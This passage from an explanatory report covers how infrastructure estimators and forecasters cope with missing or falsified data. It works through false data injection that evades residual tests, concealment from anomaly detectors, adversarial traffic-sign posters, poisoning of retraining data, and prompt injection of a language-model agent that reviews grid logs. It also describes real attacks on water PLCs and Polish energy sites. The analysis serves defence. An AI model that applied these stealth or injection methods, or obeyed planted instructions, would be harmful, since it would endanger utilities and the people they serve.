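The estimator can also stop working. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 103 reported losses of state estimation or of the contingency analysis that relies on it. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, found that none of the control-system failures in those years cut off customers, generation or transmission lines. Reported losses fell sharply over the period, but a rule change in April 2019 probably explains much of the fall, because operators seem to have concluded that they no longer had to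 report partial failures.

### How many sensors a water network needs

The same question arises in water networks, where the state consists of the pressure at every junction and the flow in every pipe. Van Gemert, Breschi and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor placement for real-life water distribution networks, ensuring observability under uncertainties*, worked out where to put sensors in three networks belonging to the Dutch utility Brabant Water. Their method needs only the map of pipes, which it uses to trace which pressures and flows affect one another. Observability therefore holds even if the utility's figures for pipe roughness are wrong, provided the map is right.

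The largest network has 132,893 unknown pressures and flows. The method placed 9,380 sensors in it, 7,260 for pressure and 2,120 for flow, which is 7.06% of the number of unknowns. The smallest network has 4,095 unknowns and needed 226 sensors. Networks with more loops generally need more sensors because water in a loop can flow in either direction.

Finding where to put the sensors took about two minutes on a laptop, but van Gemert and colleagues accept that utilities often can't install hundreds or thousands of them. They suggest that finding leaks may not require full observability. Observability means that perfect readings would determine the state, but noisy readings might still determine some pressures only roughly.

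### Filling the gaps

When the working meters don't make a network observable, engineers add pseudo-measurements, which are estimates from past data or forecasts that the software treats as extra, less accurate meters. Suppose only z13 is working in the triangle and reads 0.30. In past records, b is around 0.16 at this time of day, give or take 0.10. Adding that estimate makes the network observable again, but the software's value for b is then just the 0.16 taken from past records.

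The weight given to a pseudo-measurement matters once real readings return. If z12 comes back with its correct reading of 0.20, least squares moves b to 0.104, close to the true 0.10. If the guess had the same weight as a meter reading, b would be 0.14. A pseudo-measurement is also a poor check on other meters. If z13 jumped to 0.45, the sum would be 0.20 - 0.45 + 0.16 = -0.09, which is well within the guess's usual error, so the fault would go unnoticed.

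Neural networks can now supply the guesses that stand in for missing measurements. *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability* (2026) builds the least-squares calculation into the training of such a network, so that training can take account of the final state estimate. *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* (2025) presents a method designed to tolerate errors in the assumed spread of the guesses, which may be wrong when historical data are scarce.

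Imputation fills in missing values before the data reach a model. Simple methods use the sensor's average or last reading, and more elaborate ones use readings from neighbouring sensors. For example, *Multiple Leak Localization in Water Distribution Networks through Graph Neural Networks* (2026) interpolates pressures along the pipes from a small number of sensors and gives the completed set to a neural network that locates leaks, so most of the neural network's inputs are calculated rather than measured.

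Carrying the last reading forward works when the quantity changes slowly and the gap is short. If the link to the town's water tank broke at six in the morning, the software would keep using the last reading of 1,920 cubic metres, even though the tank would hold only 420 by nine.

A model can rely less on filled-in values if it also receives a mask, a list of ones and zeros showing which readings are real. Making the mask requires knowing which sensors have failed. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) assumes that the monitoring system has already identified them, which is reasonable when a sensor stops transmitting. But as *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) points out, a stuck sensor keeps sending plausible values, so the mask will show it as working unless a separate fault detector catches it.

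### Lost packets and the Kalman filter

The least-squares estimate uses one batch of readings at a time. A Kalman filter, which the French researchers used to adjust their load model during lockdown, also uses earlier readings. It predicts the next state from the last one and corrects the prediction when a reading arrives. If the packet carrying the reading is lost, the filter keeps the prediction, and its estimate becomes less certain.

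Take a single quantity that the system multiplies by A at each step, with some random disturbance. Let P be the variance of the prediction error, Q the variance that the disturbance adds and R the variance of the meter's error. Then

without a reading: P_(t+1) = A² × P_t + Q

with a reading: P_(t+1) = A² × P_t × R / (P_t + R) + Q

A reading limits the error from earlier gaps, because the variance after the reading, P_t × R / (P_t + R), can never exceed R, however large P_t has become. Without a reading, the old variance is multiplied by A², so errors grow on their own in an unstable system, where the absolute value of A is greater than 1.

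Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, asked how many packets such a system can lose. If each packet arrives with probability λ, independently of the others, the gaps alone multiply the average variance by (1 - λ)A² at each step. When that factor is 1 or more, the average grows without limit. The critical arrival rate for a single quantity is therefore

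λ_c = 1 - 1/A²

With A = -1.25, the critical arrival rate is 0.36. If 30% of packets arrive, the factor is 0.7 × 1.5625 = 1.09, and the average error variance grows without bound. If 40% arrive, the factor is 0.6 × 1.5625 = 0.94, and the average stays finite. For systems with several interacting quantities, applying the formula to the fastest-growing part gives only a lower bound on the critical rate.

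The result is about the average error variance. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in a second paper called *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that below the critical rate the variance can still settle into a stable pattern, provided some packets arrive. Its average is infinite because very long gaps between packets, though rare, produce enormous errors. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) adds that the critical rate depends on how error is measured. For the average size of the error rather than its square, the same reasoning gives a critical rate of 0.20 in this example.

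An engineer may learn more by asking how long a gap in measurements the system can tolerate. With A = -1.25, five lost packets in a row roughly triple the existing error. The town's tank tolerates gaps much better because an error in its estimated volume persists but doesn't multiply, so A = 1 and the critical rate is zero.

Sinopoli and colleagues noted that, in real systems, measurement losses may cluster or depend on the state of the system. They gave the example of a pursuit game in which the players being chased move towards the edge of the sensor network, so the most important readings are also the most likely to be lost.

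### When the event removes the data

Statisticians distinguish between three kinds of missing data. Readings are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one does not depend on any of the values, as when a radio link drops one packet in ten. They are "missing at random", a confusing term, if the chance depends only on what other instruments recorded. If a gauge fails in half of all heavy storms, and a rain gauge records which storms were heavy, a model can learn what the failed gauge would have read from the storms in which it worked. Readings are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything on record.

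Imputation fails when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Suppose a river has 100 floods, 90 that peak at 2 metres and 10 that peak at 5 metres, so the average peak is 2.3 metres. If a faulty link loses a tenth of the records at random, the rest will still average about 2.3 metres. If instead the gauge fails whenever the water passes 4 metres, every surviving record will show a peak of 2 metres, and so will every imputed value. Recording another thousand floods wouldn't help, because the gauge would miss the high ones again.

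The gauge on the Guadalupe River at Hunt, Texas, failed at 5:10 a.m. on 4 July 2025, during a flood that killed 137 people. The water stood at 37.52 feet and was still rising. More than six hours later, a US Geological Survey (USGS) notice, *PROJECT ALERT NOTICE (TX) Heavy Rainfall Overnight* (2025), listed the gauge as not reporting and the site as inaccessible. *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* (Bose, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) gives the peak flow as 8,892 cubic metres a second, which USGS estimated from high-water marks. The previous record, from 1932, was 5,833.

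None of the usual ways of filling the gap would have produced that figure. The last reading was too low because the river was still rising, and a model trained on the gauge's history would have had no example of such a high flow. Data from the neighbouring gauge on the North Fork would also have misled the model. The flow there peaked at 1,695 cubic metres a second, less than half the 1932 estimate for that branch, because the worst of the rain fell on the South Fork.

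Estimates based on neighbouring sensors can miss a local event even when that event didn't cause the gap in the data. *Graph-Regularized Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Variable Projection* (2026) filled in temperatures for a weather station that had been under a thunderstorm for an hour. Nearby stations had stayed dry, so the imputed values missed the cooling from the rain.

Physical equations become unreliable for filling gaps if the event has changed the system they describe. In the triangle of substations, suppose line 1–3 trips and its meter stops reporting at the same time. The power reroutes through substation 2, so z12 rises to 0.50 and z23 to 0.40. Software that still has line 1–3 in its model will fill the gap with z12 + z23 = 0.90. The check then gives exactly zero, even though the screen shows 90 megawatts on a line that is carrying no power.

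### AdaptoNet

An attacker could create that situation deliberately by blocking the measurements around a line and then disconnecting it. In *AdaptoNet*, Elias, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built a neural network to detect the lost line without first filling in (imputing) the missing data. They argue that imputation is unsafe here because it assumes the gaps are partly random, whereas the attacker chooses them to match the outage.

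Elias and colleagues first tested how an ordinary detector copes with missing data. The detector takes the voltages at every substation, or bus, and reports which lines are out. On four simulated test grids with complete data, its F1 score was between 89% and 99%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of outages detected. They then blocked readings from a cluster containing 10% of the buses, replaced the missing readings with zeros and disconnected one line inside the cluster. F1 fell below 12% on every grid, and to 0.6% on the largest, because the detector could not distinguish a missing reading from a voltage of zero.

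AdaptoNet has two modules. The first learns how the grid behaves from complete data and is then frozen. The second trains on simulated attacks and receives the measurements along with a mask showing which readings are blocked. A final layer combines the two outputs, so the second module can correct the first without overwriting what the first learned.

| Test grid | F1 with 10% of buses blocked | F1 with 20% blocked | Share of alarms correct with 20% blocked |
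|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| 39 buses | 88% | 87% | 90% |
| 57 buses | 88% | 85% | 79% |
| 118 buses | 93% | 81% | 74% |

This is a large recovery, although on the biggest grid about a quarter of the alarms were false when 20% of the buses were blocked. Performance was also below average in some parts of the grids. In one cluster of three buses on the 39-bus grid, F1 was only about 52%, because outages on neighbouring lines looked almost identical.

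The test conditions favoured AdaptoNet in several ways. All the data came from simulations, and the researchers assumed that the operator knew which region was blocked. They also set a separate alarm threshold for each region, and they acknowledge that a single threshold for the whole grid would do no better and probably worse. They compared AdaptoNet with a detector that received zeros in place of missing measurements, not with one that used a good imputation method. That detector also hadn't been trained on data with gaps, so the results don't separate the effect of the two-module design from the effect of training on blocked data.

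The mask works only if the system can tell which readings are missing. If an attacker replayed old voltage readings instead of blocking new ones, the mask would mark the old readings as available. Elias and colleagues propose replacing the mask's ones and zeros with degrees of trust, but leave that to future work.

### Cameras in glare and dust

A car's camera rarely stops sending images, but in low sun or dust they may no longer show the vehicle ahead. The software itself therefore has to detect that information is missing.

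The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is good enough at detecting when its cameras' view is impaired. FSD relies on cameras alone, and the driver has to supervise it. In 2021 Tesla began to phase out radar and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million vehicles and identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some, it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

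Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026 and has not yet decided whether there is a defect. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise each kind of obstruction and then warn the driver.

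Nine crashes among 2.4 million vehicles don't show how often the detection fails. NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a consistent search for crashes with FSD engaged, and it believes some may have gone unreported.

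## How an attacker can manipulate what an AI system sees

An attacker can choose which instrument to falsify, when, and by how much, whereas glare, slime and broken radio links interfere with measurements regardless of how much harm results. Suppose a fault corrupts the town's demand data on five random mornings a year, and errors matter only on the five heatwave mornings. The chance that at least one fault falls on a heatwave morning is about 7%, but an attacker with a weather forecast can corrupt the data on all five.

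An attacker can also adapt to the defence. The town's CUSUM alarm has an allowance of 10 cubic metres an hour to keep ordinary scatter from setting it off. Someone who controls the flow meter and knows the forecast can keep every reported error at 10. The score then stays at zero, and if the forecast is right, the records overstate demand by 240 cubic metres a day. If the utility halves the allowance, the attacker can halve the errors, and the utility gets more false alarms.

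Researchers distinguish poisoning, which corrupts training data, from evasion, which alters the inputs to a trained model. *Spatio-Temporal Graph-Based Generation and Detection of Adversarial False Data Injection Evasion Attacks* (Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to power grids. Grid engineers now take both seriously, and an IEEE task force devotes a chapter of its *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) to adversarial risks from AI. The best-understood attack corrupts state estimation, whose results feed many other tools, and it requires no machine learning.

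### False readings that agree with one another

Suppose all three meters in the triangle of substations work correctly, and an attacker adds 0.10 to both z12 and z13.

| Meter | Correct reading | Altered reading | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| z13 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| z23 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The consistency check still gives 0 (0.30 - 0.40 + 0.10 = 0). The software now calculates a = 0.40 instead of 0.30, so the operator sees 40 megawatts on a line that carries 30. The residual test does not detect the error, and would not do so even if the attacker had added 1.00 to both meters.

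A second meter on line 1–3 does not stop this attack, even if the attacker leaves it alone. That meter still reads 0.30, so the four readings no longer agree. The normalised residuals are 1.6 for z12 and z23, 2.6 for the falsified meter on line 1–3 and 3.9 for the correct one. The operator gets an alarm, but the software removes the meter with the largest residual, which is the correct one. The remaining three readings are then fully consistent with the false state.

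Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works for a network of any size, and gave the attack its name. Let a be the list of changes the attacker makes, one for each meter (not the voltage angle a of the triangle). The attack stays hidden if

a = Hc

where c is any list of errors the attacker wants to put into the state. The proof takes two lines. Least squares computes the state as x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W holds the weights 1/σ². With the altered readings z + Hc, the new estimate is

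(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) - H(x̂ + c) = z - Hx̂

These residuals are unchanged, so any test that uses only residuals gives the same result. In the triangle, c is 0.10 for substation 1 and zero for substation 2, so Hc is 0.10, 0.10 and 0 for the three meters. The attacker reports what the meters would have shown if the grid had been in a different state.

Redundant meters make this harder but not impossible. With m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any set of more than m - n meters can always find a hidden attack. The triangle has three meters and two unknowns, so controlling any two meters is enough.

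### What the attacker has to know and control

The proof assumes an attacker who knows H and can alter the right meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) concede in the journal version of the paper that both are difficult. H depends on which lines are in service, so it changes with every maintenance job and breakdown, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd before they act on it.

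An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer of them. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. Compromising four meters was enough to cause some error, and about ten were usually enough to introduce a specific error into the estimate of one chosen voltage angle. An attacker with access to a random set of meters would need between 30% and 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. A utility that can't protect every meter therefore has good reason to identify the few that matter most.

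Another objection is that the derivation uses the linear model, while real estimators solve nonlinear equations. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), an attacker who knew the operator's estimated state could still stay hidden from a nonlinear estimator, but that estimate is hard to obtain in practice.

Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that an attacker may not need so much knowledge, because the weakness lies in the residual test itself. Physics allows only certain combinations of readings, and the test may fail to distinguish a false combination from a true one if both are physically possible, regardless of how the attacker found the false one.

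An attacker might find one by studying old readings. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, propose doing this with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal readings and rebuild them. They accept that an attacker often can't realistically get access to H, and add that even grid operators may lack an accurate, current model. But their argument that the attack stays hidden doesn't work as written. In that argument, the attack pushes the readings at right angles to the combinations that physics allows. In the triangle, that would mean raising z12 and z23 while lowering z13 by the same amount, the change that the consistency check detects most easily.

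*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It simulates a 300-bus grid that follows a year of hourly demand from PJM and has sensors at only 87 buses. The attacker doesn't know the grid's layout, the estimator or the detectors, and can read and alter only the 9 to 87 sensors they already control. The attacker's software learns from past readings roughly how power flows and voltages move together. A second neural network then penalises false readings that don't resemble real ones.

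Averaged over the four levels of access, the new attack's false readings got past ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time and past a standard residual test 83% of the time. The best of the seven older attacks got past the learned detectors 57% of the time. The detectors had trained on examples of all eight attacks, including the new one, so training on examples was not enough to fix the problem. Detectors that also checked the readings against the physics of the grid caught nearly all the simpler attacks, but the new attack still got past the best of these detectors 74% of the time.

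The harm is harder to judge. The errors at all buses, regardless of sign, add up to 22% of total demand, or about 4,100 megawatts. Most of them cancel, so the error in total demand averaged only about 30 megawatts. An operator would schedule roughly the right amount of generation but could be badly wrong about which lines were close to their limits. Islam and colleagues did not simulate what operators would do next.

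The evasion rates also apply to single hours. A detector that misses 84% of attacked hours still raises about four alarms in a day-long attack, compared with about one false alarm on a normal day. The method would therefore be more useful to an attacker who needs to stay hidden only briefly than to one who needs to stay hidden for a week. All these results, from 2009 onwards, come from simulated grids.

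### Small changes that mislead a forecaster

An attacker who targets a forecasting model has no residual test to pass, and small coordinated errors in the readings can move the forecast much further than random errors of the same size. Suppose the town's forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last 100 hourly readings, and every weight is either 0.1 or -0.1. If each reading is wrong by 2 cubic metres in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the forecast typically moves by about 2. An attacker who raises the readings with positive weights by 2 and lowers those with negative weights by 2 moves the forecast by 20, although each change is only a tenth of the normal hourly error. Neural networks can have the same weakness, and an attacker who can't see the weights may be able to infer from the model's outputs which readings to raise and which to lower.

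*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both an attack of this kind and a defence. It used three sets of real electricity records: more than ten years from 12 PJM regions or companies, six and a half years from Romania, and three years from 321 individual customers. The targets were TimesFM and TimeLLM, two large pretrained forecasting models. One attack, DGA, requires only the ability to query the forecaster. Another, GenIAS, generates realistic-looking anomalies.

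The study measured damage as relative squared error, which compares the squared change in a series with the series' own variation. On the PJM data, DGA changed TimesFM's forecasts by 0.66 and TimeLLM's by 0.83 on this measure, so the forecasts became much less useful. But the altered inputs scored 2.42, so on average the attack changed the readings by more than their normal variation, and by more than it changed the forecasts. This average may mislead, because the score becomes extremely large when demand is almost flat. For the individual customers, the input score was over 500,000.

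The defence has a detector and a repair step. In the detector, six small models each use different evidence, such as the time of day or whether the forecaster can predict the latest readings from earlier ones, and a seventh combines their outputs. The best version, built around TimeLLM, had F1 scores of 0.92 to 1.00 across all datasets and attacks. Other versions scored as low as 0.78 on some DGA tests, and the anomaly detector built into TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model, never scored above 0.32. The training data included examples of both attacks. Neither attack was designed to evade this detector, so an attacker who studied it would probably do better.

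When the detector rejects a stretch of data, the repair step finds a similar clean stretch from the same customer's past and uses it to decide how much of the fast variation to remove. This cut the distortion of the inputs by 35% to 83%. The benefit to forecasts ranged from 9% with TimesFM to 89% with TimeLLM. Repair was much less effective in unusual conditions.

| Conditions | Rejected stretches that could be repaired | Reduction in input distortion | Repairs that made the forecast worse |
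|---|---|---|---|
| Normal season | 94% | 62% | 2.1% |
| Change of season | 73% | 43% | 8.4% |
| Rare events | 55% | 29% | 9.7% |

If no past stretch is similar enough, the system leaves the data unchanged and simply forecasts that recent demand will continue. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the protection weakest in heatwaves and storms, when an attacker could do the most damage. Detection and repair together took at most 14.5 milliseconds, within the 16 that Shi and colleagues allow for control messages. They ran the system offline on recorded data, and no utility was using the forecasts in its operations.

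### Hiding an attack from a water plant's detector

Many anomaly detectors for industrial plants use a neural network that has learned to reconstruct normal sensor readings. The detector raises an alarm when the network reconstructs the latest readings badly. An attacker who has tampered with a pump or valve would therefore want the sensors to keep showing readings that the network can reconstruct well.

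Erba, Taormina and Tippenhauer (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much of the data an attacker would have to falsify to avoid detection. On WADI, a water distribution dataset, the detector's recall (the share of attack readings it flagged) was 0.68 before any concealment. Altering the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors cut recall to 0.12. The same approach worked against three kinds of neural network, even when the attacker had no access to the detector's internals. Erba and colleagues also ran the attack live on an industrial testbed, which is stronger evidence than a simulation, though a testbed lacks the customers and night-shift staff who might notice a problem with a tank.

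That detector was weak, as it had already missed about a third of the attack readings. Takiddin and colleagues later used power grid simulations to test a wider range of detectors against attackers with different levels of knowledge. Attackers who knew the grid and detector fully reduced detection rates by 5% to 26% more than ordinary false data did. Attackers who had to invent a plausible grid of their own reduced them by 3% to 13% more. The most robust detector learned only from normal data and took account of both the grid's layout and the order of events. It outperformed the others by 5% to 53%.

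Takiddin and colleagues also explain that published detection rates of 99% deserve suspicion because most come from small simulated datasets in which the detector is tested on the same simple attacks and grid layout it was trained on.

### Altered road signs and commercial cars

An attacker may not need to touch any electronics to mislead a car's vision system. Researchers have printed stickers that stop a neural network from recognising a stop sign (a hiding attack) and posters that it mistakes for a sign (an appearing attack). Until recently, they had mostly tested these attacks on academic models.

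In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks that use stickers to hide traffic signs from recognition systems. They tried the attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. They designed the stickers on public AI models because carmakers keep their own secret. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But one of the functions they tested failed every time, so the low average does not mean that car is safe from these attacks.

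Memory seems to be a large part of the explanation. Once one of these cars recognises a sign, it keeps the sign and its position in memory until it has driven past. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to work every time the camera gets a usable look. An attack that works on 90% of looks will hide the sign on only 35% of drives if the camera gets ten independent looks. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, some attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

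Memory has the opposite effect on false signs, because a single mistake is enough. A poster that fools the camera on 10% of looks will register as a sign on 65% of drives. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that people would take for logos or graffiti but a car would read as a sign. The pictures fooled production cars from two leading brands 97% of the time. In wider physical tests at different distances, angles and light levels, they succeeded 83% of the time on average.

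These tests used real signs and cars, so they are closer to field conditions than any of the grid experiments. They measured whether the car recognised a sign. A wrong speed limit on the dashboard is a nuisance if a person is driving, but it is more serious if the car brakes by itself. Ma and colleagues examined automatic braking on a research platform, PASS, where their false signs always caused an unnecessary emergency stop. A car could check signs against a detailed map, but the map won't include temporary signs at roadworks.

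### Poisoning the data used for retraining

Retraining keeps a model's forecasts in line with real changes in demand, but an attacker who can alter the demand records can use it to make the forecasts wrong. Suppose the town's forecast of the morning peak starts at 1,500 cubic metres and moves each day by a quarter of the gap between the forecast and the recorded peak. If the attacker reports a peak 20 cubic metres below the latest forecast every morning, the forecast falls by 5 cubic metres a day, even though true demand stays at 1,500.

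| Day | Forecast | Reported demand | True demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,480 | 1,500 |
| 21 | 1,400 | 1,380 | 1,500 |
| 41 | 1,300 | 1,280 | 1,500 |
| 61 | 1,200 | 1,180 | 1,500 |

The forecast falls by 5 cubic metres a day. If daily errors have a standard deviation of 40, a CUSUM test with k = 0.5 allows an error of exactly 20, so the alarm never sounds. After 60 days the town pumps 300 cubic metres too little, the same shortfall that the new housing caused. The damage occurs the next morning even if the false records stop then.

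A frozen copy of the original model would reveal the problem, since it would still forecast 1,500 while the records showed 1,180. But that gap could also mean that a large employer had closed. The tank's measured level is better evidence, because it would fall by more each morning than the recorded use could explain, unless the attacker falsified the level sensor too. Updating the model more slowly would make the attack take longer, but the forecast would also take longer to follow real change.

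This choice arises in two parts of the defence that Shi and colleagues built. Its library of clean past data stays fixed after installation, so an attacker can't corrupt it later, but the system can't add examples of new conditions either. That helps to explain the weak repairs after a change of season. The detector, by contrast, compares new data with a running record of data it has accepted. Any attack it misses enters that record and could make the next attack look more normal.

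Poisoning can also target an attack detector. If someone adds examples of an attack to its training data and labels them "normal", the detector learns to ignore that attack. Takiddin and colleagues describe this form of poisoning but test only evasion. The 60-day example is also a calculation and was not tested on a working forecaster. A real utility's checks on its records might stop such an attack in the first week.

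### Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same form, as text, so it may follow a sentence in a document that reads like an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. The sentence can be in an email, a web page, a maintenance log or an image that the model can read, and a person skimming the same file may never notice it. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against commercial assistants that read email and web pages.

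False meter readings must obey the physics of the grid to escape notice. But operators can't use equations to check whether a sentence in an outage request describes the work or is meant to steer the software. Filters can look for suspicious wording, but an attacker can keep rephrasing until a version gets through.

The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can send commands could carry out the instruction directly. In California, people still decide on outage requests, so a planted instruction would have to influence the staff's decisions. The most likely harm there would be a missing warning, because an operator can check a strange recommendation but has no reason to look at a request that the software didn't flag.

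Shi and colleagues tested a language-model agent in a similar position. The agent used Claude Code to read device logs from a simulated grid and report signs of an attack, and people had to approve its plan and check its reports. The logs contained 18 periods with attacks and 180 without, spread over 30 days. After seeing some worked examples, the agent found 14 of the attacks and raised five false alerts. A set of fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised eight false alerts.

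Much of that accuracy may come from the system discarding any warning whose cited timestamp, device and log line don't all match the real log. This check would probably catch the false warning if a planted instruction led the agent to invent an attack. It would not help if the instruction led the agent to leave out a real attack, and it would accept a forged log line as real.

Shi and colleagues list forging logs as one of the attacker's aims, but their robustness tests used only the kind of damage that accidents cause. Cutting off a quarter of the log reduced the share of attacks found from 78% to 67%. Adding noise to 10% of the text reduced it from 78% to 72%. None of the damaged logs contained an instruction to the agent, so these results don't measure the risk of prompt injection, where one well-placed sentence might be enough to mislead the agent.

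## What attacks on working infrastructure have looked like

Researchers have mostly tested their attacks on estimators, forecasts and language models in simulations or on test equipment. The people who attacked working utilities in 2025 and 2026 used simpler methods. They usually got in through equipment exposed to the internet, often with a default password. Official accounts of these attacks describe no attempt to mislead a machine-learning model.

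### The attacks on US water systems in July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI by 30 July, and the count later rose to at least 12 states. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* reports that CISA said in late August it had seen the campaign target more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems during July, commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. That figure counts all targeted systems, including those whose customers noticed nothing.

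A utility's PLCs sit at wells, pumping stations and towers across town, and a cellular modem is a cheap way to connect to them. If the modem puts a PLC on the public internet, strangers can connect to it too. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued jointly with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes attackers who did so. They changed the PLC's password, which locked out the staff, and its IP address, which cut it off from the utility's other computers. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment and in some cases could no longer use it.

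The harm depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could run the site by hand. Some utilities reported flooding, and others lost pressure. Pressure normally keeps untreated groundwater from seeping into the pipes, so losing it can lead to a boil-water notice. CISA (2026) confirmed in its alert of 30 July that the attacks had led to such notices and to "sustained manual operations", which strain a small staff.

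Attacks on the water systems of two Minnesota cities were among the milder ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that Braham isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted its plant within about 90 minutes, while residents drew water from the city's tower. In Plymouth, the attackers disabled PLCs that track water level, pressure and pumps, but the water supply continued.

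Storage gave Braham time, and it would do the same for the town with the 2,000-cubic-metre tank. If the town's pump stopped for 90 minutes overnight, it would deliver 285 cubic metres less, and if the plan didn't change, the tank would hold 135 at nine instead of 420. An operator who knew about the stoppage could keep pumping through breakfast at 200 cubic metres an hour and finish with 735, but this would use some expensive daytime electricity.

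The FBI also describes altered PLC programs, which are harder to notice than a changed password because the PLC can appear to work normally. At least one organisation found such changes after spotting discrepancies at several sites. Restoring a backup helps only if the backup predates the change, so the FBI advises utilities to check backups for malicious logic before using them.

CISA and the FBI identify the outside firms that install and maintain this equipment as a source of risk. Some of the modems do not appear in the utility's records, so even a well-run utility can be exposed without knowing it. Contractors also tend to set up equipment the same way for many customers, so an attack that works on one may work on the others.

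### Who was responsible

Within days of the Minnesota attacks, US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind them, though the assessment was not conclusive. CyberAv3ngers, a group that US officials link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility. In late August, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain.

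The best evidence for Iranian involvement is an earlier campaign against similar equipment. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which several agencies updated on 22 July, formally attributes that campaign to hackers affiliated with Iran. But anyone can use a default password, so the similar methods are weaker evidence than they would be if the attack had needed rare skills. The claim of responsibility isn't conclusive either. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, considers Iran the likely culprit but notes that Iranian groups often exaggerate what they have done.

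CSIS credits Minnesota and other states with preventing severe effects such as flooding and contamination by switching quickly to manual overrides and backup water. The FBI's reports of flooding suggest that this did not work everywhere. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that, according to CISA, none of the attacks caused significant disruption. That may understate the effect on a town that has to boil its water, but no report describes a long loss of supply to a large population.

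### Poland, December 2025

The attacks on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, did more damage to equipment and took more preparation. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national cyber incident team, CERT Polska, likens them to arson. The attack on a fourth target, a smaller heat and power plant, became public only in August, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

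| Target | What the attackers did | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Damaged controllers and other devices at the substations that connect the farms to the grid | Grid operators lost communication and remote control, but the farms kept generating |
| Large plant heating almost half a million customers | Stole data over several months, then tried to wipe computers | Security software blocked the wiping, and heat supply continued |
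| Manufacturing company | Tried to disrupt its operations with the same wiping software | No effect on energy supply |
| Smaller plant heating 50,000 residents | Shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant | Combined production of heat and power stopped briefly, but heat supply continued |

The attackers had enough access at the farms to put generation at risk of interruption. CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the Polish grid would have stayed stable at that time even if all 30 farms had stopped. The result could be different if an attack stopped more farms or came on a day with less spare generation.

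The loss of communication would still affect a forecasting or monitoring tool. One attacker stopped thirty farms from reporting on the same day, in weather that made their output harder to estimate.

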